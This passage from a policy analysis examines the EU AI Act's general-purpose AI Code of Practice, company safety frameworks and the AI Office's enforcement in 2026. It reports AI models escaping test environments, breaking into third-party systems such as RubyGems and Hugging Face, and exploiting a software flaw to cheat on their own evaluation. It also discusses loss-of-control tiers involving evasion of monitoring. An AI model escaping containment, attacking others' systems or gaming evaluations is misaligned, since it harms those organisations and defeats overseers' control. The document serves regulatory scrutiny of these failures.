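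Meta's absence became more important in 2026 as its models improved. In October it released Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work, but it published no benchmarks (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta had not decided whether to release the model's weights, and the same article said this decision would determine its obligations under the Act. But *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had explained a month earlier that the open-source exemption applies only to models without systemic risk.

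On 30 November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the upcoming EU launch of its Muse agent (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*). The agent's paid version runs on the Muse Wonder model. If Meta offers that version in Europe and the model carries systemic risk, the AI Office will have to judge a leading developer's safety measures without the Code as an agreed basis.

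Signatories and non-signatories face the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. PPC Land reported that Meta's revenue was $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $225 billion, and 3% of that is nearly $7 billion.

### What the signatures prove

Shortly after the first list appeared, *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, argued that technology companies may complain about rules from Brussels but will mostly try to comply, because they do not want to risk breaking the law or damaging their reputations. Nemitz and Oueslati had described the same pattern before the Code came out. They wrote that Google once claimed it could not handle requests under the right to be forgotten, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

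The dispute over outside assessment fits Chatham House's account. Google and Microsoft both opposed making such assessment mandatory before release, but both signed even though the chairs kept the requirement. However, Chatham House was writing four days after the duties began to apply, when companies had had almost no time to comply. A company that signs is only promising to comply, and it can later withdraw.

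Companies may also have signed because the text had become acceptable to them. OpenAI and Anthropic both described the Code as building on their own practices, and Google thought the final version was better than the first. These statements do not show that lobbying made the text acceptable, because the chairs drew on companies' existing safety frameworks from the start, and some developers might have signed a version that nobody had lobbied to change. However, the text did not simply repeat what companies already did, since Microsoft had objected that the proposed access for outside evaluators went beyond usual practice.

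OpenAI's condition is a small example of how seeking signatures could give companies the leverage that Nemitz and Oueslati had warned about. If the AI Board had insisted on stricter wording in July 2025, OpenAI would have been released from its promise. OpenAI's speed is also consistent with the allegation that leading US companies saw the text before publication, although most of the ideas were already public in earlier drafts.

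Nemitz and Oueslati also claimed that US companies refused to sign in order to show support for their government. The list of signatories mostly contradicts this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed while Washington was attacking European technology rules, and among the large American developers that took a public position, only Meta refused outright.

The Commission could have given the Code general validity, which would have made signatures unnecessary. The 2026 amendment removed that option, and signatories will be free to reject an updated text, so companies may have more leverage over the next revision than they had in 2025.

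Records from the last months of drafting would be the best evidence of whether companies used this leverage. If a provision was still in the chairs' working text in May 2025 and disappeared after a company said the provision would keep it from signing, the threat probably worked. If the chairs had already dropped the provision for legal reasons, the company's signature would be weak evidence of its influence. The chairs' duty of confidentiality lasts until July 2030, but the Commission's correspondence could become public sooner.

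Whether companies complied reluctantly or signed a text that required little of them depends on how much they had to change. A developer that starts to bring in outside evaluators for a risk it used to test alone has taken on a real burden, unlike one that only renames its existing safety policy. Meta is a useful comparison because it is subject to the same law but did not sign. If its testing and reporting prove as thorough as those of the signatories, the Act probably mattered more than signing the code.

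## Company practice and enforcement since the Code was signed

The Code changes what companies do only where it goes beyond their existing practice. Two publications from 2025 help establish what that practice was. Later evidence comes mainly from documents companies wrote about themselves and from several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

### What companies did before the Code

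*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the sixteen safety commitments in the third draft with safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents published by more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures in those commitments, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

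The study did not assess whether any company complied. A relevant passage may cover only a small part of a measure, and a company may not do everything it has written down. The study therefore shows that most of the draft had some precedent in the industry, but not that companies were already carrying out the duties in it. That precedent weakens the complaint that the chairs were inventing duties.

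Two days after the final text came out, Henry Papadatos, who had commented on the drafts, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks the Code specifies. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and lacked comprehensive risk management for cyber offence, while Meta's left out loss of control.

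Papadatos considered risk modelling and risk estimation the largest advances. Companies often skipped writing out how a harm could come about. They typically tested what a model could do and compared the result with a threshold, without estimating how likely or severe the harm would be. Papadatos also counted external evaluation and published summaries as improvements, since several companies had not released any safety framework.

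These two accounts are compatible. Five companies can each have a sentence about a measure while none of them covers every risk.

### OpenAI's published framework

Companies send their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, so outsiders have to rely on published summaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, summarizes the company's Framework under the Code in enough detail to compare with the Code's requirements.

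| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Assess the four specified risks and search for others | Lists the four and no others |
| Probability and severity | Estimate both for each systemic risk | Estimates for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control; an approach to manipulation is at an early stage |
| Measurable tiers | Required for all four specified risks | Three tiers each for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control; none for manipulation |
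| External evaluation before release | Required for each systemic risk, with two exemptions | OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators |
| Development and internal use | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Applies to models deployed externally, and to internal deployment "in some cases" |
| Model Report updates | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | OpenAI decides every six months whether to update, with similar exceptions |
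| Security | Identify the attackers the company must resist | Lists safeguards and mentions insiders, but names no outside attackers |

The list of risks improves on the situation Papadatos described, but the treatment of harmful manipulation is thin. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release. Microsoft made much the same argument in April 2025, when it unsuccessfully asked the chairs to make the assessment of manipulation optional. If OpenAI's unpublished Framework also lacks a measurable tier for manipulation, the company has in practice taken part of the exemption Microsoft requested.

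OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are more developed. At the second of three levels, a model matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people monitoring its chain of thought. At the third, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except for the parts about AI self-improvement. It does not state which level its current models have reached.

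OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Few cases of discrimination would come near either figure, though these are only examples of severe harm. Still, OpenAI lists no fifth risk, which gives some support to Hacker and colleagues, who doubted that companies would consider discrimination in practice. OpenAI may have considered discrimination and explained why it left it out in a Model Report that only the AI Office can read.

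### Changes in documents and changes in practice

The summary shows that OpenAI now describes its work in the Code's terms, but it is much weaker evidence that the work has changed. When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it wrote that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document explains how its practices align with legal requirements.

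The same document also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish one. Since the Code requires publication only where necessary, California's law may be the stronger reason the document is public.

OpenAI gave a broader account of its compliance on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. Much of what it listed predated the Code and had already appeared in its 2025 statement on signing it. The newer items included a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its most capable cyber models, and work since May 2026 with European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI linked that work to the Commission's separate plan on cybersecurity and AI.

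Some internal procedures appear to be new, or at least newly formal. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company's provider in the EU, now oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI promises to assess its framework every 12 months, publish material changes within 30 days and draw up a plan if it finds it has not followed the Code. Making directors in Dublin answer for risk decisions is a more substantial change than adding a heading to a document, although the summary does not show whether the board has ever altered a decision.

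In the security section, OpenAI wrote in May that it runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default. That same month, some of its AI systems got into RubyGems, a platform for sharing software. In July, two of its models escaped from a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet so they could cheat on their own evaluation. The isolation therefore probably existed but failed, and comparing documents would not have revealed that failure.

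GovAI's study of biological risks found that companies differ widely in how they test and report, so OpenAI's summary does not show what other companies do.

### The first months of enforcement

In the year before August 2026, the AI Office mostly received information from providers and discussed compliance with them, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, described the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. From 2 August 2026, the Office could demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and the Commission could fine companies. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

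The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cites an Agence Europe report that more than 30 providers received requests. Only about seven signatories appear to have models with systemic risk, so many of the recipients probably had to answer only the general questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

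Virkkunen described the questions to the most advanced developers in October. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The chairs' text has already shaped the AI Office's questions about external evaluation and containment. The external evaluation requirement comes from the Code rather than Article 55, and Google and Microsoft had both tried to make it voluntary. The AI Office now treats it as one of three subjects worth raising first. The containment question similarly stems from the chapter's instruction that companies treat their own models as possible insiders and isolate them.

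The Office also set up a tool for whistleblowers, which the chairs had requested in July 2025. Employees can use it to report concerns, though it does not itself protect them from dismissal. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

The more serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Bertuzzi (2026) reported on the investigation in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, and on doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

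By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The last question is directly relevant to OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, because the second tier includes the ability to evade monitoring.

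On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies. The reports do not name Google as a target, although Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test.

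### Whether companies reported the incidents in time

Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of knowing or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved. Papadatos's summary of the final text lists cyberattacks among such breaches. Outsiders can only partly check compliance from the public record.

| Incident | What the Commission received | Was the five-day limit met? |
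|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May 2026 (OpenAI) | No formal report, as the Commission confirmed in September | Probably not, if the incident was serious enough to count |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 (OpenAI) | Notice before OpenAI went public, and apparently a serious incident report | Unknown without the dates |
| Three organisations, disclosed in July 2026 (Anthropic) | Notice before Anthropic went public | Unknown without the dates |

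The evidence that companies informed the Commission of the two incidents disclosed in July comes from officials quoted in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, who said that both companies had told them before the news became public. This is better than learning of the attacks from the press, but it does not show that the companies reported them promptly, since a company could delay its announcement for weeks and still tell the Commission first. Informal notice may also lack the details that the Code requires in a first report.

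Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, wrote that OpenAI did file a formal report, but that the Act might not have required it. The article appeared on 8 September, days before OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems incident, so it presumably refers to the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the Act did require the report, but that future incidents of this kind might fall outside the reporting duty.

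The clearest problem is the incident at the RubyGems platform. Its operator, Ruby Central, accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May and had to delete over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its systems had used the platform only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

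OpenAI has two possible defences. First, it may have learned only recently that its systems were responsible, since Euractiv called the incident newly discovered. That would explain its silence over the summer but not a continued failure to report. OpenAI had publicly confirmed its systems' role by 12 September, so the five days for reporting would have ended on 17 September at the latest. Second, it may have filed a report after the spokesperson's statement.

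The other defence is that the incident was not serious enough. Euractiv noted that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be. The Code sets reporting deadlines for serious cybersecurity breaches, as well as for harms such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers those other harms but does not mention cyberattacks as such, so the Code gives the AI Office a firmer basis for asking why a signatory did not report a breach. But what counts as "serious" is still open to dispute. Four days of suspended registrations and hundreds of malicious files seem serious for the people who depend on the platform, but nobody has reported any lasting damage.

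Fischer and Presta (2026) argued in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. This overstates signatories' freedom under the rules, because the Code sets deadlines and specifies the contents of a report. But it is close to what happened in 2026, when the AI Office depended on OpenAI and Anthropic to recognise an incident, investigate it and decide that it was serious.

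### Whether the rules cover testing and internal use

The escapes pose a harder legal problem because they happened during tests. The Act is a product law, as Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares, and its main concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before either happens. Lawyers therefore questioned in October whether the AI Office could act on these incidents.

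The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of such testing describes a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A regulator might argue that a test becomes a real-world test when it reaches other companies' live systems, but a model that breaks out of a simulation does not fit the definition well.

The Commission relies on a broader argument. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This position predates the incidents. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as quoted in METR's template for developers, put the start of the lifecycle at the large pre-training run and called for continuous risk assessment from then on.

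The Code's rule on acceptable risk covers development and use as well as release, and METR's template applies it to all three stages. OpenAI's summary is narrower, covering internal deployment only when the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. But a model that breaks out of its test environment seems to fit that description, and OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model "evading the controls" of its developer.

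But the Code cannot extend the Act, and the Commission fines companies for breaching the Act. A signatory that breaks its promise about a model the Act does not cover may face criticism but probably no fine. How much this matters depends on the model's status, as Northmere's invented model Tern can illustrate.

| Situation | The Act | The Code's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tern is on sale in the EU and breaks out during a new test | Probably applies, because Tern is already on the market | Covers it |
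| Tern breaks out during a test before its release | Disputed: the research exemption conflicts with the lifecycle argument | Covers it, as development |
| Northmere uses Tern only for its own research and never sells it | Probably does not apply | Covers it, as use, but with little legal force |

Stan described one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's flagship. If that model was already on sale in Europe, the incident belongs in the first row and the exemption should matter much less. If the other model had not been released, the Commission could face a different legal argument for each model.

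Papadatos worried most about models that a company trains and uses only for its own research. In July 2025, Papadatos wrote that these models were outside the Code's scope, and called this a crucial gap because they are a major source of loss-of-control risk. The Code's wording suggests that its drafters wanted to cover them. But Papadatos was right in practice, because the regulator cannot enforce a company's promises about these models and must rely on its goodwill.

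The Commission may not need to settle the question in full. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they occurred during internal research. On this view, the attack is evidence of how well a company manages risk in general, including for models it already sells. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested a related approach to Soares, checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their promises under the Code. Those promises include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. In its summary, OpenAI also lists a serious incident as a possible reason to update a Model Report. The AI Office could ask for that update without deciding whether the original test was exempt.

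A company could also argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct before 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's powers began. The three incidents in the table above all happened before that date, though the duties had applied since August 2025. The argument would be less convincing for a report that was still missing in September.

Gori also raised the question of fault. EU product liability law lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Article 55 points to the second approach because it requires companies to assess and mitigate risks.

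### Safety researchers after the drafting

People from the AI safety field have continued to take part, both in official posts and from outside. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has worked for years on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, chairs the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, which took part in drafting the Code.

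The panel is advisory, but its alerts can extend Article 55 to models below the computing-power threshold, and the Commission needs the panel's expertise because it has few specialists of its own. Virkkunen explained the first information requests in opening remarks to the panel on 9 October. The Commission also plans to use a pool of specialised AI safety firms, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Campos had predicted that the Code would create demand for such work.

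Rights groups also gained a formal position on 16 November, when the Advisory Forum, a separate body of outside stakeholders, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology as one of its two co-chairs. Her organisation had led the legal criticism when the third draft made assessing discrimination optional.

The people who argued over priorities during drafting are now arguing over them in enforcement. In August Lázaro Cabrera urged the Commission not to devote its resources "solely to cyber-offence and loss-of-control" risks, and to ask whether companies had adequately considered fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers must address. However, the Commission's reported questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern security,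 monitoring and agents that hacked other organisations. That focus is a natural response to the year's events, but there has been no public examination of what has happened to discrimination on companies' risk lists.

In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on how companies should interpret Commitment 8, the duty to assign responsibility for risk, and what they should do first. The report examines the measure's wording, purpose and surrounding law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and makes recommendations based on the results. The publication record names no individual author, so it does not show whether safety researchers wrote the report. Interpretation of the Code has continued since the drafters finished, and the regulator's published checklist may influence companies more than the measure's original wording did.

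Other researchers have pressed the EU from outside. In November 2026 The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the heads of EU governments. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the EU to:

- enforce the Act and the Code fully, moving from information requests to model evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market;
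- build the capacity to check what companies declare, for example about computing power and test results;
- support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

The second request addresses the chapter's reliance on companies' own judgements, which the AI Office can challenge only if it can reproduce some of the work behind them. Because Moës is linked with The Future Society, the letter and the panel's leadership come partly from the same small circle. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how widely experts agree with it.

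### The pace and resources of enforcement

The most concrete criticism is that the AI Office has too few staff. Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the Office's powers began. The chairs had asked for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. If this is the same unit, it had little more than a third of the staff they requested. The Office's powers began just after the first publicly known attack by an escaped agent.

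Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make the shortage worse. They found that governing agents requires deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. They also note that the Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, which can delay a response when an agent built on a general-purpose model causes harm. Their more fundamental doubt is whether checking companies at intervals suits systems that act continuously. The RubyGems case supports this point, since the platform cleaned up in May and OpenAI confirmed its role only in September.

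Critics also find the AI Office's steps too cautious. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the August requests a necessary first step but wrote that requests alone do not enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, thought the Office already had the powers it needed but lacked political backing, resources and technical expertise. Pandit questioned the powers themselves, arguing that a company facing restrictions on one model can say it has fixed the problem or moved on to another model, while regulators still need a way to prevent the next incident.

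Not everyone wants the Office to concentrate on catastrophic risks. Axel Voss, the conservative MEP who had questioned the selection of the chairs, hoped it would not waste its limited capacity on "niche concerns" and would align itself with the Commission's regulation of online platforms. Another MEP, Michael McNamara, warned that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American business, as it had done with EU competition rules for digital markets. Both spoke in the first days of August, before most details of the incidents were public.

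Fines may also deter less than their size suggests. Papadatos noted that many advanced AI companies already spend far more than they earn, and might accept a fine of 3% of turnover as a cost of doing business. Losing access to the EU market would hurt them more, but the Commission would find this harder to justify if it still lacked the staff to test the model itself.

The Commission replies that the law is adequate and that enforcement is under way. In September a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The record partly supports this. The Commission sent its first requests three weeks after gaining the power to do so, rejected voluntary documents it found insufficient, and was preparing formal investigations within about four months. That is not obviously slow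 for a new regulator dealing with some of the world's richest companies.

Enforcement is slower than the companies' model development. The investigations planned for December concern models that OpenAI and Anthropic tested in the spring and summer, and both companies have since released newer ones. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) predicted that the Code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the Office's first choices would influence whether companies treated the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. If the Commission opens proceedings over a missing report or an inadequate risk assessment, companies will have to defend their practices as well as their documents.
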